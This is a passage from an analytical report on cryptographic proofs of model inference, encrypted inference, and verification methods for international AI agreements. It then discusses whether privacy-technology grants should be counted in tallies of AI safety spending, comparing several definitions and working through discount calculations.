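*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) describes Themis, a system that runs a model with 8 billion weights on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens. Themis takes about six minutes on one Nvidia H100, compared with more than 27 minutes for an earlier system. Without encryption, the same run would take a small fraction of a second on that chip.

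### Proving a score on a test

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), in *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, give the example of a benefit for people who earn less than $30,000. An applicant could prove that they qualify without revealing their income. A developer could similarly prove that a certain model got a certain score on a test without revealing the weights:

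1. The developer commits to the model by publishing a digital fingerprint of its weights. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the weights, and the developer cannot later pass it off as the fingerprint of a different model.
2. The evaluator sends the questions. The developer computes the model's answers and keeps a record of the intermediate numbers.
3. The developer uses this record to produce a proof that the committed weights and these questions lead to these answers.
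4. The evaluator checks the proof against the fingerprint, the questions and the answers, then counts how many answers are right.

The developer has to commit to the model before seeing the questions, or it could train the model on them first. The developer still reads the questions afterward, so the evaluator can't safely reuse them. A zero-knowledge proof of this kind hides only the model, whereas an enclave can hide both the model and the test.

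Checking a proof can take much less work than repeating the computation. Language models spend most of their time multiplying grids of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a developer multiplies two small ones and reports a result with one mistake, since the last number should be 50:

A = (1 2 / 3 4), B = (5 6 / 7 8), claimed A × B = (19 22 / 43 51)

The evaluator picks a random pair of numbers, say r = (3, 5), and computes B × r = (45, 61) and then A × (45, 61) = (167, 379). Multiplying the claimed result by r gives (167, 384) instead, so the claimed result is wrong. Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices in the usual way takes a billion multiplications, while this check takes three million. If the evaluator picks r from a large enough range, a wrong result has almost no chance of passing.

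In a zero-knowledge proof, the evaluator can't see the matrices, so the developer commits to the numbers in them and answers random challenges about those numbers, masking the answers with more random numbers. Scaramuzza and colleagues explain how to do this without the evaluator having to send the challenges. The developer derives each challenge from a fingerprint of everything committed so far, and so can't pick easy ones. For steps other than addition and multiplication, the developer proves that each input appears with its output in a published table.

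Rounding causes a further problem because ordinary AI chips can round their results differently depending on which other requests they are processing. A tiny difference can change one word of a reply and therefore every word after it. *Sable* (Solberg 2026) avoids this by converting the model to whole-number arithmetic, which always gives the same result. The converted version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model, chose the same next token as the original 86.3 percent of the time. On two newer models, the conversion changed MMLU scores by at most 1.6 points. The proof applies only to the converted model, though a test score proven this way is likely to be close to the original model's.

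### What the proofs cost

In 2025, proofs about language models were very slow. *DiFR* (2025) cites a general-purpose system that needed about 2,646 seconds to prove a single token from a model with 7 billion weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds for one run of a model of that size with zkLLM, a more specialized system. The same paper proposes a much lighter check, in which the provider takes 6 milliseconds to commit to all the intermediate numbers and then reveals those along one path through the network, along with the weights on that path.

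In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which hides all the weights. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that FlashProve can prove about 110 tokens per second for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on one H100. The only earlier proof of that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

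The table compares these systems with Themis and with *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which produces proofs about training. The hardware differs, so the comparison is rough.

| System | Task | Weights in the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose system (2025) | Prove one token | 7 billion | 2,646 seconds |
| zkLLM | Prove one run of the model | 7 billion | 388 seconds |
| Sable | Prove 4,096 tokens | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds |
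| FlashProve | Prove 1,024 tokens | 401 billion | About 9 seconds, in batches of 24 |
| zkLLMPoT | Answer one 512-token challenge about training | 13 billion | 131 seconds |
| Themis | Run a model on 128 encrypted tokens | 8 billion | About 366 seconds |

At FlashProve's speed, one H100 would need nine to ten hours to prove a model's score on a multiple-choice test as long as WMDP, which has 3,668 questions. Checking the proof for one question takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor, so checking all of them would take about 17 hours, or much less on several processors. A safety institute could easily afford the computing time for both steps.

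Applying the method to the leading models in everyday use would be much harder. Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token, and FlashProve's tests covered 1,024 tokens at a time. Solberg proved sequences of up to 16,384 tokens. At that length, about half of the work goes into attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones. The work for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, so it would be some 3,700 times greater at a million tokens, which an AI agent can process in one long task.

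FlashProve also uses 70 to 95 times as much chip time as running the model normally. No large company will multiply its computing bill that much to prove every reply, but a regulator could ask for proofs of a random sample. Suppose a company secretly uses a different model for 1 percent of its replies. The company commits to all its replies, and the regulator then picks 1,000 at random for it to prove. The chance that all 1,000 came from the right model is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. If each reply fits within 1,024 tokens, one H100 could produce the proofs in less than three hours.

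That would work only if the company served the whole-number version of its model. Song (2026) argues in *FlashProve-Next* that companies don't do this, so an honest company might be unable to prove that its model gave a particular reply. Song instead proposes that the company run its ordinary model, with its usual rounding, and commit to the intermediate results. The company then proves only a random selection of steps, within a small tolerance for rounding.

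If half of the computation is false, the probability that 105 random checks all miss it is 2^−105. Song sets this probability so low because a dishonest company could keep generating proofs until one passed. Even with 2^64 attempts, its chance of success would be at most 2^64 × 2^−105 = 2^−41, less than one in a trillion. But with Song's default settings, a company could falsify just under half of the work on every reply and still pass. Catching a company equally reliably when it falsifies only a tenth of the work would take 691 checks in place of every 105. The prototype is also slow. It takes 450 seconds of chip time to produce a proof about a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

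Proofs about training are much further from practical use. At 131 seconds per challenge and one challenge for every 512 tokens, a single prover would need about 8,000 years to cover a trillion-token training run. An inspector could sample the run instead, as in the check based on memorization, but that check requires access to the weights and data. Scaramuzza and colleagues found that most research on zero-knowledge proofs for machine learning covers running a model, and little covers training or preparing data. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, knew of no working system that linked proofs about a model's data, training, evaluation and use. Without those links, a regulator might receive a valid proof about one model's training and another about a different model's test score.

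### Checking an agreement on AI

Suppose two countries agree not to train models above a certain size. To trust the agreement, each needs to know which chips the other has, what they ran and for how long. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, divides the task into four parts. The verifier must confirm that declared models and outputs came from the declared computations, and that the models have the properties the agreement requires. It must also account for all computing at known data centers and make sure there are no hidden data centers.

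Accounting for computing works much like auditing a budget. A data center with 10,000 chips has 10,000 × 30 × 24 = 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can confirm what the chips were doing for 7 million of them, 200,000 remain. At 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, those hours would allow

200,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 2.9 × 10^23 operations

which is about 3 percent of the EU's 10^25 threshold. That is too little to hide a training run of that size, but the same gap at 35 such data centers would be enough if they could train a model together.

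Baker and colleagues describe six ways to verify compliance, three technical and three based on people. Security features built into AI chips could give the most precise information, but they depend on suppliers that one side may not trust, and countries might have to replace chips that turn out to be insecure. Devices that intercept data between chips, or sensors that measure power use, could work with existing chips. Whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence agencies need the least preparation, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how well those people keep quiet. Baker and colleagues think each approach could eventually verify compliance on its own, but they expect that for now a determined country could get around the technical ones.

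Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also conclude that most of the methods they examine need years of research, but that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to send text but not the much larger updates that training requires. This limit would need only minor changes to existing equipment, though the compression used in decentralized training would make it less effective.

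Ansari rates 20 methods on a scale from deployable to speculative. The table gives some of these ratings, along with Scher and Thiergart's estimate for FlexHEG, a tamper-resistant processor that sits beside an AI chip and monitors it.

| Method | What it does | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Counts the chips at a site | Deployable now |
| Power monitoring | Detects large-scale computing | Deployable now, but can't identify AI training by itself |
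| Location check | Times a chip's replies to distant servers | Near-term |
| FlexHEG | Compares a chip's activity with what its owner declared | Under two years to design and test one version |
| Counter built into a chip | Records how many operations the chip performs | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread |
| Proof of training | Shows that a training run went as declared | Needs research |
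| Joint control of training | Blocks a run unless several governments approve it | Speculative |

Ansari points out that the methods a treaty would most need are among the least mature. If chip companies began work on built-in counters now, the counters would not be widespread until between 2032 and 2034. By then, advanced chip-making may no longer be concentrated in a few companies that governments can easily influence. Ansari argues that the devices don't have to be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves evidence. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard.

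Both reports rely more on repeating samples of the declared work than on zero-knowledge proofs to check what a chip was doing. Repeating an hour of work takes roughly another hour, compared with 70 to 95 hours for a proof at FlashProve's rate. But whoever repeats the work needs the model and the data, so the two sides would need a data center that both trust not to leak them, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". A country could send a zero-knowledge proof abroad and keep the weights at home, which may justify the extra computing time when the two sides are rivals.

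FlashProve might already help with a simpler agreement, in which countries pause all training and a verifier only needs to confirm that chips are running permitted models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, supports work on such checks but warns against relying on them alone. Checking training is harder, but it would allow countries to restrict training without stopping it. David (in Somerville) (2026), who disclaims expertise, writes in the post *Recent work on AI workload verification* that with today's tools, a pause would probably mean shutting data centers down. Better verification would let data centers keep operating, which should make governments more willing to sign.

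Companies have driven much of the recent progress on proofs. Anthropic developed FlashProve with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, and Solberg works for MoonMath.ai. At least one government grant has had the same general purpose. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded the University of Birmingham's *Privacy-preserving AI Safety Verification*, which was scheduled to run from April 2025 to September 2026. Judging by its title, the project uses privacy technology for the sake of AI safety, unlike the NSF and EU programs.

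### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that a model gave certain answers is not evidence that the model is safe. If a model scores badly on a test of weapons knowledge only because it refuses to answer, the proof of its score is still valid. Baker and colleagues make the same point about treaties. Even if a verifier can confirm that a model stayed under a limit on the number of operations, someone still has to show that the limit reduces the danger.

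Developers can also choose which computing to declare. A developer could give valid proofs that every reply came from a permitted model while training a forbidden one at a secret site. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for hidden data centers, because few companies make advanced chips. Cryptography contributes little to that search, which depends on customs records, inspectors and intelligence agencies.

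The proof systems also have narrower gaps. Solberg notes that FlashProve doesn't check a model's random word choices, and that a provider could cut a reply short and prove the shorter version. Anthropic's team used Lean, a proof-checking language, to verify the protocol's main security guarantees, but only tested the software that implements the protocol. A bug in that software could still let a false proof through.

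### Encrypted use and hidden misuse

Homomorphic encryption hides a user's prompts and the model's replies from the company that runs the model. Patients, lawyers and evaluators could ask sensitive questions without having to trust the company's staff or worry about hackers stealing its logs.

Encrypting requests would also hide misuse. The company could not read a dangerous request, report it or look for similar ones from other accounts. It could still run a filter on the encrypted text, but the result would be encrypted too. The filter could output 0 for a dangerous request and 1 for any other, and the server could multiply every number in the reply by that output. A dangerous request would then produce only zeros, and the company would learn nothing about it.

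This would block some misuse, but the company wouldn't know if a user had tried 500 versions of the same question, or if one of them had worked. Engineers would have no real examples to use in improving the filter. The company could limit how many requests each account sends, since it would still see each request arrive, but this would also restrict honest users.

Encrypted use currently adds almost no risk. Themis takes minutes to process a short prompt, and it runs a model that anyone can download and use privately. The risk would be greater if encryption became efficient enough to use with a model whose weights are kept secret because of the model's capabilities. Enclaves could cause this problem sooner because they hide prompts with little extra computation, though a filter inside an enclave could report abuse to the company. A cautious company could offer fully encrypted use only for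 models whose weights it would be willing to publish.

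## Whether a privacy grant counts as AI safety spending

People who add up spending on AI safety often have little more than each grant's title and abstract to work from. They may not be able to tell from an abstract about encrypted computation whether the result will help inspectors check a treaty or help a user hide a dangerous request. They therefore need rules for what to count, and those rules differ in how they treat privacy.

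### How existing tallies treat privacy

The clearest exclusion of privacy research comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks AI research with help from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO counts research as AI safety if its main subject is making AI systems do their intended jobs in real use with few harmful side effects. Robustness, explainability, alignment, monitoring and undesired bias all qualify, but ETO notes that "most research into privacy-preserving machine learning does not qualify".

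ETO seems to count bias but not privacy because the harms occur at different times, although NIST lists both among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. A lender's model that rejects good applicants because of their race fails at its job while in use. ETO places its note on privacy under the responsible production of inputs, such as labeled data. Work on producing inputs counts only if it directly affects how the finished system behaves. Federated learning mostly protects data holders during training, so it would usually fail this test. However, a chatbot that recites a patient's diagnosis causes harm in use, so research to prevent that could qualify, which may be why ETO wrote "most".

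ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023, around 2 percent of all AI research. CSET staff labeled some articles by hand, and ETO built software to apply their definition to the rest. ETO describes the definition as very broad, so if it leaves privacy out, the reason is not a narrow focus on catastrophe.

At least one count of philanthropic AI safety grants covers only research on the risks of very advanced AI and explicitly excludes privacy, along with fairness, disinformation and effects on jobs.

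Other analysts omit privacy without giving a reason. In *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, Toner and Acharya (2022) looked for groups of papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a model learns what people want instead of following a fixed goal. They found eight groups, containing 15,197 papers. Their search terms included "adversarial example" and "human feedback" but nothing about privacy. They warn that their three areas don't cover all safety work. Toner later co-wrote the case for using privacy technology to open AI systems to outside scrutiny, so the omission is poor evidence that she considers privacy irrelevant.

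In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by their approach to preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. Unlearning is one of their 11 categories, with two papers, but they define it as making models worse at dangerous tasks. They have no category for privacy. They also excluded research that supports AI governance, such as ways to make models harder to steal, although they call it potentially valuable. Most work on enclaves and cryptographic proofs would fall under that exclusion, so its absence is only weak evidence about its value.

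The omission is more surprising in *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which reviews 383 papers and argues that the field should cover much more than threats to human survival. Privacy is not among its eight types of risk. The search method may be part of the reason, since the database search found only papers with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. A paper on private federated learning could easily have none of these words there.

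Lists of research topics also differ on privacy. One long list of technical safety agendas from 2025 has entries for unlearning and for defenses against poisoned data, but none for privacy. Another from the same year groups privacy with attacks on models and theft of their weights, and puts fairness among topics less associated with safety, which is nearly the opposite of ETO's view.

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) make the best-developed case for counting privacy work as AI safety. They argue that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI, and they explicitly include privacy and surveillance. Canada's research program takes a similarly wide view in practice. Lowey lists privacy among the near-term risks of AI in describing the program, and reports that its directors ruled out research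 on AI's environmental effects to keep the focus on safety. At least one of their first grants, however, was partly for privacy. FAS also counts privacy, but as part of trustworthy AI.

| Source | What it counts | Treatment of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | Research on making AI work as intended, with few harmful side effects | Excludes most of it explicitly |
| Toner and Acharya | Three areas of technical safety research | No category |
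| Delaney and colleagues | Company research on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse | No category, but includes unlearning of dangerous abilities |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Mainly peer-reviewed research motivated by safe AI | No category |
| FAS | NSF grants for trustworthy AI | One of four categories |
| CIFAR | Canadian grants for short- and long-term risks of advanced AI | Funds some of it |
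| Harding and Kirk-Giannini | Any project that aims to reduce harm from AI (a proposed definition) | Includes it explicitly |

Counting the three unnamed efforts, seven of these tallies and lists set out to cover AI safety as such. Six of the seven leave out all or most privacy research, but only two do so explicitly. Most people who tally AI safety work therefore seem to leave privacy out, but this doesn't show that most of them considered it and decided it doesn't belong. The sample is also small, and most of the seven count papers or topics rather than money.

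### The argument for leaving it out

The people who exclude privacy rarely explain why at length. Their likely reasons can be put together as an argument:

1. A tally should count a grant by its main aim.
2. Privacy grants aim to prevent privacy harms, which are not catastrophic.
3. Privacy techniques leave a model's behavior unchanged.
4. Any indirect benefit to safety is too weak to count.
5. Privacy law and commercial interest would pay for the work anyway.

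If a tally covers only catastrophic risk, the first two premises are enough to exclude an ordinary privacy grant. The claims about behavior and indirect benefit are meant to rule out exceptions. The claim about law and commerce differs because it concerns what a grant adds rather than its purpose.

### Counting by main aim

Without a rule that safety must be a main aim, almost any AI research could count as safety research, since so many papers include a paragraph on safety. ETO does not count an otherwise unrelated article just because it includes a short impact assessment. Counting secondary aims raises FAS's estimate for trustworthy AI to about 18 percent of AI funding.

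One objection to classifying grants by stated aim is that the aim depends partly on presentation. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that two teams could run similar experiments on current models, and only one might describe its work as preparation for dangerous future systems. A tally based on stated aims would count only that team. NSF's program for privacy-preserving data sharing raises a similar problem. Before it had paid for any research, its stated purpose shifted from safe AI under one president to American competitiveness under the next, so the tally would have stopped counting it as AI safety work.

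An analyst can avoid this problem by classifying grants by the work they pay for. NSF's awards pay for tools that let people use sensitive data, so they would fall outside a tally of catastrophic risk spending under either president. Open Philanthropy's *OpenMined software for AI audits* describes a grant for software that gives outside researchers and auditors access to advanced AI while preserving privacy, security and intellectual property. The grant's purpose is to provide that access, and preserving privacy is a condition for it. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* also lists $615,000 for the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign to develop zero-knowledge proofs for AI audits.

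The corrected rule is sound, but it now excludes only privacy technology grants that mainly pay for something other than making dangerous AI safer. That is probably still most of them.

### Whether privacy harms can be catastrophic

Mass surveillance is a privacy harm that, unlike a leak of medical records, could help a tyranny last indefinitely. Past secret police forces needed many people to read letters and listen to calls. AI could prevent opposition from forming by reading everyone's messages, identifying people who might organize, and alerting the authorities before those people met.

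Harding and Kirk-Giannini make this point more generally. They argue that many catastrophic risks are larger versions of social harms that researchers already study. Their example is AI undermining democracy until people permanently lose political power. The resulting permanent global dictatorship should count as a catastrophe even though humans, rather than AI, would be in control.

This shows that privacy harms can be catastrophic, but it justifies counting few privacy grants as AI safety spending. Differential privacy restrains only organizations that choose or are required to use it, and a secret police force would neither choose to nor have to. Federated learning could even help a government train a surveillance model on records that phone companies and banks refuse to hand over.

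The objection is stronger for research that prevents anyone from gathering the data. If a phone company uses secure aggregation, it never holds the individual updates, so a future government can't seize them. Homomorphic encryption could keep a chatbot's conversations from both the company that runs it and any government that demands the company's records. A grant to make such protections harder for a government to remove could reasonably count as reducing catastrophic risk, but a grant to help agencies combine their databases could not, even if it used some of the same mathematics.

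### Changing a model or checking it

Federated learning leaves a model's behavior roughly unchanged, and an ideal enclave doesn't change it at all, because the model should give the same answers there as on an ordinary computer. Differential privacy and data deletion do change what a model can recall, but they mostly affect its recall of particular records, and dangerous abilities tend to draw on many records.

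A more serious problem is that much accepted safety research doesn't change a model either. Tests for dangerous capabilities leave the model unchanged, as do most methods for understanding its internal workings. In the survey by Delaney and colleagues, mechanistic interpretability made up 24 percent of companies' safety papers and safety evaluations 11 percent. Excluding work because it leaves behavior unchanged would rule out most of that 35 percent too. ETO also counts monitoring and testing as safety research.

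Most privacy research neither changes dangerous behavior by AI models nor helps anyone detect or control it. Exceptions include proofs designed for audits and enclaves built for testing models.

### How much indirect benefit should count

Some privacy research may help with safety later, even if that isn't its purpose. ETO excludes such work by requiring a direct and proximate connection to the safe use of AI. A more accurate model may also be more reliable, but ETO would not normally count a paper on improving accuracy in general. Without such a limit, a tally of safety spending would have to include research on faster chips and better statistics.

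A commenter on the blog post *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* gives another reason for strictness. They think that aligning AI probably needs "really focused attention", and that people trying to do something else are unlikely to solve its core problems.

The history of enclaves and cryptography is evidence for counting indirect benefits too. Chip makers developed enclaves for cloud customers, and evaluators later used them to test Gemini with secret questions. The cryptographers who first worked on zero-knowledge proofs were not trying to verify language models' answers. Analysts who credited only direct benefits in earlier decades would have missed some of the research these tools depend on.

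But that history does not show that a new privacy grant will be equally useful. Most research leads to nothing comparable, and the successes were easier to recognize in hindsight. The last steps also needed separate money, much of it from funders and companies with a direct interest in AI safety. An analyst who credits indirect benefits should also subtract indirect harms. Better data sharing may help developers train more powerful models, and encrypted use of models may hide misuse. For many grants, it is unclear whether the net effect would be positive.

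This is a good reason to exclude an ordinary data-sharing grant. It is a weaker reason to exclude research on the security of enclaves, because evaluators already rely on them and a flaw could expose a dangerous model's weights. An analyst would only need to know that the research covers the kind of hardware evaluators use, which might well be in the abstract.

### What law and commerce would pay for

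Companies have several reasons to fund privacy research without grants. Delaney and colleagues consider three incentives for companies to do safety research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation, and more useful products. All three apply to privacy, since a leak can damage a company's reputation, regulators can fine it for violating the GDPR, and federated learning lets it use data it could not otherwise collect.

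FAS is less optimistic about the private sector. It suggests that companies may underfund many kinds of trustworthy AI research that academics could usefully do. This seems especially likely for research that reveals flaws in a company's own products. University researchers showed how to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves, and a company has little reason to pay outsiders to show that its chatbot can reproduce private records.

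An analyst who excluded all work with a commercial motive would leave out much of the safety research that companies publish. The largest category in the survey by Delaney and colleagues, with 39 percent of papers, covers better ways of training models with human feedback. They note that the best-known of these methods began as a safety technique and also makes models more helpful to users.

Deciding what to fund and measuring what has been spent are separate questions that should not be confused. A foundation deciding where to give should ask what would happen without its money, and Delaney and colleagues study incentives to inform that decision. Someone measuring how much the world spends on safety should count the money whoever provides it and for whatever reason. If companies are likely to fund privacy research, that is a reason for a donor to give less to it, but not a reason to leave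 existing grants out of the total.

### What the choice does to the totals

In FAS's study of NSF grants, robustness received about 6 percent of AI money, interpretability 2 percent and fairness 2 percent. Privacy had reached about 6 percent by 2022. Together they make 16 percent, and without privacy they make 10 percent, so leaving it out reduces the total by

6 / 16 = 37.5 percent

or well over a third. If privacy's share was 5 percent, the figure in FAS's summary, the reduction is exactly a third.

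This calculation combines five-year averages with privacy's share in the last year, when it was highest. If that share grew steadily from almost nothing to 6 percent, it averaged about 3 percent, and leaving privacy out would reduce the five-year total by about 23 percent.

Whether privacy is counted could also change the apparent trend. FAS found no clear trend in the combined share, even though privacy's share rose by 5 or 6 points. If the combined share stayed level, the other three categories must have fallen by about as much as privacy rose. With a constant total of 13 percent, for example, they would have fallen from 13 percent to 7. A tally that left out privacy would then show support for trustworthy AI nearly halving, even though the total had not changed. FAS's samples are too small to establish such a decline, and it saw no clear trend in any of the three. But anyone who reports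 growth or decline in safety funding should check whether the result depends on counting privacy.

An analyst can also count part of a privacy grant as safety spending. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* estimates how much academics in neighboring fields contribute to AI safety, and concludes that their contribution is at least comparable to the work funded by effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that pays for much of the research on catastrophic AI risk. The post expresses high confidence that the contribution is notable, but low confidence in its numbers.

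The reader who wanted more focused research replied that work from the effective altruism community was worth about 70 percent of the total, which would mean discounting other work by much more than 80 percent. The right discount depends on how much of that other work there is. If outside researchers do ten times as much work and produce the remaining 30 percent of the value, each unit of their work is worth

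(30 / 70) / 10 ≈ 4 percent

as much as a unit of focused work. Counting 5 cents of each dollar is therefore a reasonable illustration for neighboring fields in general, though privacy may deserve less than robustness.

The table applies several discounts to NSF's figures. The calculations use the $342 million that NSF's computing directorate spent on AI in fiscal 2024, on the assumption that the shares had not changed. Each row counts the other three categories in full.

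| How much of each privacy dollar counts | Trustworthy AI's share of AI money | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 16% | $54.7 million |
| 20 cents | 11.2% | $38.3 million |
| 5 cents | 10.3% | $35.2 million |
| None | 10% | $34.2 million |

At 5 cents, the result is only $1 million higher than with full exclusion, so the choice between 5 cents and zero matters little for a rough total. The important choice is whether to count nearly all of the privacy money or nearly none.

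A discount is much less useful for judging individual grants. Suppose that, of 20 privacy grants of equal size, one is entirely relevant to catastrophic risk and the other 19 are irrelevant. Counting each at 5 percent gives the right total but the wrong value for every grant. A funder who relied on the discount would undervalue the relevant grant and might turn it down, even though a safety program should support it.

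Whether an analyst counts programs or individual grants can matter even more than how they treat privacy. FAS notes that NSF's special programs for trustworthy AI spent about $20 million a year, or 2.5 percent of the nearly $800 million for AI research across the agency. When FAS sorted individual grants, it found 10 to 15 percent in the computing directorate alone. An analyst who counts only programs with a suitable name will miss most of the relevant grants, whatever rule they use for privacy.

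Two counts of similar size can also cover different research. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes a search by Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco for groups of papers on trustworthy AI, in which privacy was one of the most prominent topics. They found 18 groups, with 29,858 articles over five years. ETO counted about 30,000 AI safety articles over a similar period, but that count leaves out most privacy research. ETO warns that the two counts only partly overlap. An analyst could avoid much of the confusion by reporting privacy separately, so that readers can include or exclude it.

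### Five grants under four rules

The table classifies five grants, or groups of grants, under four of these rules. The last column counts privacy work at 5 percent and all other work on trustworthy AI in full. It counts projects that combine the two as if each stated aim received an equal share of the money.

| Grant | ETO's definition | Main aim is to reduce catastrophic risk | Aims to reduce any harm from AI | Amount with privacy at 5 percent |
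|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning for hospitals | Probably not | No | Yes, if it develops privacy protections | €50,000 of every €1 million |
| ELSA (about €10 million) | Mostly | No | Yes | About €6.8 million |
| SecureAI call (€21.2 million) | Mostly | No | Yes | About €16.2 million |
| Canadian memorization grant (C$100,000) | Probably | No | Yes | C$52,500 |
| OpenMined grant ($10.9 million) | Probably | Yes | Yes | $10.9 million |

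TRUMPET, the EU project for cancer hospitals, is an example of the first row. It counts under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition because it develops privacy protections. A hospital project that only used existing software to find tumors might not count. Their definition is wide, but it excludes research that aims to do good with AI rather than to prevent harm from it, so it does not cover every use of a privacy technique.

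ELSA, the European research network, is harder to classify because it supports many kinds of work. ELLIS's *10 million euros of funding for the development of the virtual center* (2022) reports about €7.5 million from the EU and €2.5 million from the United Kingdom and Switzerland, for 26 institutions and companies. CORDIS's *European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI* lists privacy as one of three main challenges. Dividing the funding equally among them gives privacy €3.3 million, which counts as €170,000 after the discount.

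An analyst could sort the more than 120 papers that ELSA's researchers published in the network's first 18 months instead of guessing how the money was divided. Some of the work closely resembles TRUMPET. According to ELLIS Freiburg, one of ELSA's six test cases uses federated methods to analyze genetic and clinical data across Europe, led by the European Molecular Biology Laboratory and Nvidia. A keyword search for "safe AI" would find ELSA and could easily miss TRUMPET, even though both fund privacy work for hospitals.

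The European Cybersecurity Competence Centre (2026) lists four expected outcomes for the SecureAI call. Three concern attacks on AI systems, and the fourth concerns privacy technology. Dividing the budget equally among them would assign €5.3 million to privacy. But the Centre also asks for "robust federated learning", which means protecting a privacy technique against sabotage and so fits both categories. The deadline for proposals was September 15, 2026. Once the EU announces the winners, an analyst should classify each project separately.

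The Canadian grant came from an AI safety program, but that label doesn't settle whether the money counts as AI safety spending. Splitting the grant in half would be artificial, because Brooks describes a single set of techniques for both unsuitable images and memorized private information. The grant fits ETO's definition because both problems appear when people use the model. It doesn't belong in a tally of spending on catastrophic risk. That could change if the project showed that its methods also removed dangerous abilities, but methods developed for deleting data have mostly worked poorly for that purpose.

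Good Ventures' grant to OpenMined shouldn't be discounted to 5 percent of its value, because the privacy technology is a means of testing the most advanced models. Discounting it on the basis of the technology alone would count the $10.9 million grant as about $550,000. A tally that excluded all privacy technology would omit the grant, although it is the only one of the five made mainly to reduce catastrophic risk.
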